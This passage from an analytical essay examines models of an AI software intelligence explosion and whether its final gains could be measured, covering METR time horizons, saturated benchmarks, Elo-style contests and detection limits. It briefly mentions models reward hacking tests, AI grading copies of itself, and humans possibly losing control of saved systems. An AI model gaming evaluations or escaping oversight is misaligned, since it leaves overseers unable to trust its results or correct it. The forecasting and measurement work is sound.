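Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that writing it out let others see what followed from their own assumptions. But he agreed that this estimate was especially ungrounded. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of each gain, then asked others to review the results. He accepted that the true uncertainty was probably wider than his ranges, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He still thought the paper contained some evidence about the ceiling, because ten orders of magnitude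 is a huge gain by historical standards and r could easily fall below 1 along the way.

The reader's objection seems right, and it matters a lot for the fastest cases. Forethought concludes that AI progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year unless a major new approach appears. But this follows mostly from the assumption that at most 16 years of progress remain. With r at 2.5 and the other inputs at their medians, raising the room for improvement from 11 to 22 orders of magnitude would cut the shortest doubling time from 30 hours to less than four.

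Forethought cites an essay in which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Returns could fall early if the remaining gains needed enormous experiments, or they could stay high until software was within a factor of ten of its ceiling. Yet even if r stayed at its median of 1.2 all the way to the median ceiling, the shortest doubling time would be about two and a half days. A more distant ceiling therefore adds much more speed when r is high than when it is only just above 1.

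### Whether there is room for a last day

An order of magnitude is 3.32 doublings, so Forethought's 6 to 16 orders of magnitude equal 20 to 53 doublings, with a midpoint of 37. The simulation instead uses four doublings for each year of progress, which gives 24 to 64.

In the earlier calculation, where the first doubling took a year, software had to double 9.5 times before only one day remained if p was 2, and 57 times if p was 1.2. The estimated room for improvement easily allows 9.5 doublings. Fifty-seven is above the top of the range by the direct conversion, but just inside it by the simulation's own conversion. A faster start reduces the number of doublings required, as the last column shows for Forethought's median case, in which the first doubling takes 11 days.

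| Growth exponent p | Doublings before the last day if the first takes a year | If the first takes 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 21 | 11 |
| 1.39 | 27 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 57 | 32 |
| 1.05 | 268 | 168 |

The last row matters most because it uses an exponent of 1.05, which Forethought's median inputs imply at the start. Even from a fast start, software would have to improve by about 50 orders of magnitude before the last day began, three times as many as Forethought's upper bound. On these estimates, the ceiling rules out an explosive last day unless the feedback is much stronger than the median. All the figures in the table assume that p stays constant. If r falls as software approaches the ceiling, p falls too, and software would have to improve even more before the last day.

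AI might become superintelligent long before it reaches the ceiling. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems as good as top experts would then have 30 million that were far better than any human researcher.

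If that is enough for superintelligence, AI needs about 20 doublings to reach it, the low end of the estimated range. The time needed for the last tenfold gain then depends mainly on the exponent, p. If the first doubling takes 11 days, that last gain takes less than eight hours when p is 1.39 and about 20 days when p is 1.05.

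## Whether the final gains could be measured

A tenfold gain in eight hours would be over before most of today's serious tests of AI had finished. Measuring the end of a takeoff could run into several separate problems. The tests might be too slow, or so easy that every new system passes them. They might also work well and still produce data that fit both an explosion and ordinary steady growth.

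### Tests that take longer than a doubling

If software efficiency doubled every 2.4 hours, it would grow about a thousandfold in a day. A company that ran a one-day test would then get results for a system about a thousandth as efficient as the one it had by the time the test ended.

On a hyperbola, this gap opens late and then very quickly. The table shows how much A grows while a one-day test is running.

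| Time left until infinity when the test starts | Growth during the test if p is 2 | If p is 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3% | 9% |
| 10 days | 11% | 31% |
| 2 days | 2-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 25 hours | 25-fold | About 3,800-fold |

Real tests often take longer than a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes testing a new model on a set of tasks, with six attempts at each task and about 1,000 runs in total. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without really doing the task.

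If p is 1.39, a two-week test falls a full doubling behind when 59 days remain. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress reaches ten times its starting speed at roughly that point. Slow tests would therefore cause problems even in a takeoff that took far longer than a day. This is partly a safety problem because, as Rodriguez points out, each round leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build the next.

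A slow test would delay measurement of the gains but not prevent it. The company could start a new one-day test every hour on the latest version of its system. It would then get a result every hour, each a day out of date, and could eventually reconstruct how the system had improved over the whole period.

Testing is also part of each round of improvement, so unless AI researchers adopt changes blindly, the loop can't run faster than the tests that guide it. If software were doubling every 2.4 hours, some test would probably produce useful results within that time, though it might measure only something narrow, such as how efficiently a small model learns.

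### Scales that run out

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times people with relevant skills as they do each task, though for some tasks it relies on estimates. It then fits a curve to a model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A four-hour horizon means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, however long the model itself takes.

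This method needs some tasks that the model usually fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This helped only briefly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, got an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the remaining tasks gave little evidence of its limit. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

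Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might cut the longest horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. In May it added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR has since lengthened the scale. It published new results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports second-hand in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6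 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

The 16-hour ceiling was therefore a limit of one set of tasks, and it lasted about six months. METR could catch up because the length of the tasks models could complete doubled less than twice in that time. Working at the same speed, METR could not have caught up if task length had been doubling every day. Timing people is also slow, since somebody has to work for a month to establish that a task takes a month.

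Tests with a maximum score stop being useful more abruptly. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

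A score of 5% means odds of 19 to 1 against solving a problem, and 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1 in favour. The odds improved about 770-fold, or by nearly ten doublings. If each doubling of ability also doubled the odds, which is only an assumption, a thousandfold takeoff would raise scores on a test like this from near the bottom to near the top. The test could not measure any gains after that, however large.

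### Measures that exaggerate or hide an explosion

Some measures have the opposite defect and go to infinity when nothing infinite has happened. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the example of the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate drops by one percentage point a month.

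| Months | Failure rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 7.5 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 9 | 1% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0% | Infinite |

The values in the last column follow an exact hyperbola with p equal to 2 and reach infinity after ten months. At that point the system merely stops making mistakes on these tasks, and it might still be hopeless at harder ones. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, which comes from the choice of measure. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that a different set of coordinates removes it.

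METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the last column. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's set, whatever their length. A system could achieve that and still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas. Ord therefore thinks time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting a singularity.

The choice of scale can also change the shape of the curve. Researchers often measure chess programs in Elo points, and on that scale the programs have improved roughly linearly. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent by about a third every year, and its progress can be correctly described as linear in Elo points or exponential in odds.

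Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale. A quantity whose number of zeros doubles every year grows faster than exponentially, but the number of zeros grows only exponentially. A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. If A becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Only a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, would hide the singularity.

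A logarithmic scale makes an approaching singularity less conspicuous. In the two-year example with p = 2, A rises 730-fold before the last day. On a scale that adds one point per doubling, A gains one point in the first year, 8.5 in the second year before the last day, and infinitely many during the last day.

Results also depend on the kind of task. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's own research tasks also widened between June and October 2026. One of these series could therefore grow hyperbolically while another grows slowly.

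### Telling an explosion from steady growth

Even an observer who could measure A perfectly might not know what to conclude from its history. Li and colleagues studied this problem with a model in which progress comes in separate improvements, or "ideas". Each idea multiplies A by 1 + h. The wait for the next idea is random, but ideas arrive at an average rate proportional to A^e, where e is again p − 1, so each idea makes the next one come sooner on average.

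The date of the singularity is the sum of all these waits, so it is random too. With the researchers' usual illustrative values (e = 0.39 and a starting pace of about 15.4% a month), the model gives the following results.

| Effect of each idea on A | Average time to infinity | Middle 90% of cases | Chance of infinity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
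| Adds 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

One early or late breakthrough can move the date by months, whereas the timing of many small ideas averages out. Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given average, the date is most predictable when all the ideas are the same size. Real ideas vary in size, which would widen the ranges.

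The uncertainty doesn't shrink relative to the time left as the end approaches. If each idea doubles A and the average wait for the next one has fallen to a day, A will reach infinity in 4.2 days on average, with a 90% range of about 2.1 to 7.1 days.

Li and colleagues then asked how many ideas an observer must see before concluding that progress is accelerating. They made the task as easy as they could. The observer sees every idea arrive, knows the normal rate of arrival, and knows exactly how much each idea would raise that rate in an explosion. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer decides once between steady and accelerating progress, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. When ideas are small, the number needed is approximately

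n = 3.19/ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = e·ln(1 + h)

Here ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each idea. The two possibilities hardly differ at first, but after k ideas the logarithms of their arrival rates differ by kℓ. The next wait provides evidence roughly proportional to the square of that difference, so the total evidence after n ideas is roughly proportional to ℓ²n³. Since the observer needs a fixed amount of evidence, the number of ideas required is proportional to the cube root of 1/ℓ², which Li and colleagues call a cube-root law. If each idea speeds up research by an eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many ideas.

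| Effect of each idea on A | Ideas needed | Growth in A by then | Average time taken | Average time left (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months (9.4 to 10.8) |
| Adds 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months (4.4 to 6.9) |
| Doubles it | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months (0.9 to 2.8) |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | About 8 days (2 to 19) |

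The observer gets more warning when progress comes in small ideas, because they arrive more often, even though the observer needs to see more of them. If progress comes in large jumps, the observer can be sure of the acceleration only near the end. But someone who has just watched A grow 512-fold knows that AI has improved, even if they are still uncertain whether the growth is exponential or hyperbolic. The detection limit therefore supports the claim that warning would be short, but not the claim that nobody could measure the gains.

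Real observers would do worse than this. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that someone who didn't know the normal rate would need about 59% more ideas. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough. Someone who repeated the test after every idea would also raise false alarms more often than the allowed 5%.

Nobody has a list of ideas to count, either. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use the episode to show how much a count of outputs differs from a count of valid, independent advances.

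Existing records have similar problems. METR found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbola did, but only for models released up to March 2025. Lee wrote in April 2026 that the later acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact, because the confidence intervals had become so wide. The doubled pace that METR has since found at Anthropic is better evidence of acceleration, but it can't show which curve progress is following.

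Ord's more basic objection would apply even with perfect data. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on how growth responds to A at every level, including levels nobody has yet seen. In the two-year example, A reaches 1,000 when about 17 and a half hours remain. If the percentage growth rate stays constant from then on, A doubles every 12 hours and never becomes infinite. Exact measurements from the almost two years before that point would be the same in both cases.

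Measured returns over a limited period therefore can't confirm or exclude a singularity, but they are still evidence. Ord accepts that it counts in favour of an explosion if a 1% rise in A has been raising the speed of progress by more than 1%, and against it if the increase has been less than 1%. He also suggests looking at whether that response has been getting stronger or weaker. But near the threshold, tiny differences decide what happens, and measurements of intelligence are rough.

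### How the gains could still be measured

Contests between systems don't have a fixed maximum score. A company can play each new version against earlier ones at a game, or have one attack a computer network that the other defends. If every new version is twice as strong as the last, it wins about two games in three, and a hundred games would clearly show the difference. The tenth version would beat the original about 1,000 times for every loss, which is hard to measure directly, so the company can compare neighbouring versions instead. Playing a hundred games for each of the ten steps would estimate the total gain with a typical error of about a factor of two, provided that strengths multiply along the chain as they do in the Elo system.

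Computers could play many of these games in minutes, so contests could measure progress even during a very fast takeoff. They would work for strategy and other skills that can be tested in games with a clear winner. They would be less useful for judging whether a system can cure diseases, and they can't measure further gains in a game once both sides play it perfectly.

Another approach keeps the problem fixed and measures the time or compute needed to solve it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. A pass-or-fail test would have missed this gain, since every entry passes. This kind of measure is close to software efficiency, which most hyperbolic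 models describe, and a two-minute run is short enough that it could easily track a doubling every 2.4 hours.

The speedrun also shows the weaknesses of this approach. A trick that helps a small model may not help a large one. Small gains are hard to separate from luck. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Measuring the resources needed to solve an old problem also doesn't capture the ability to solve a new one.

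AI could speed up testing by writing and marking the tests itself. For some problems this is already easy. A computer can instantly multiply two large prime numbers and ask a system to recover them from the product. Using longer primes always makes the test harder, but it measures only one skill. Tests of judgement are much harder to automate. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

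That result describes current models. An AI that could do all AI research could presumably design good tests, since that is part of the research. People would still have to decide whether to trust its grading, especially if it was testing a copy of itself. Human checks could restore some confidence, but they would slow the tests down again.

If tests are slow, the simplest solution is to keep a copy of every version and compare them afterwards. If a takeoff lasted a day and the company saved its system every hour, researchers could spend the next year giving all 24 versions the same week-long tasks. They could also write harder problems once they knew how strong the last version was. This would capture almost any gain that people, or AI systems they trusted, could recognise. The results would come too late to help anyone decide whether to stop, and the method assumes that people still controlled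 the saved copies and the computers needed to run them.

### What to track beforehand

Generation times are among the most useful things to record before a takeoff because, under Ord's theorem, a singularity depends on them. Companies can time their training runs and experiments without knowing how to measure intelligence. If rounds of self-improvement stopped getting shorter while test scores kept accelerating, a forecast of a singularity would lose much of its support. Companies would have to record each important kind of round separately, because quick changes to a model's instructions could hide that training still took months.

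Better data on software efficiency would also be useful. In Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of simulated cases. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs, more than any other input. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by regularly training a new model to the same level of ability and recording how much compute it took.

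The size of individual improvements affects how much warning there would be. The 82 steps of the NanoGPT speedrun averaged about 4.4% each. If all AI progress came in steps of that size, Li and colleagues' formula would require about 50 of them to detect an explosion, leaving about seven months at their starting pace. A hobby project with a small model is a poor guide to progress at the largest companies, and an average doesn't show whether a few jumps were much bigger. But those companies could log their own improvements in the same way.

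Li and colleagues suggest tying preparations to the current doubling time rather than a calendar date. In their model with doubling-sized ideas, a response that takes a year has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The model starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95% chance. With 1% ideas and the same starting pace, there would still be about three months to spare.
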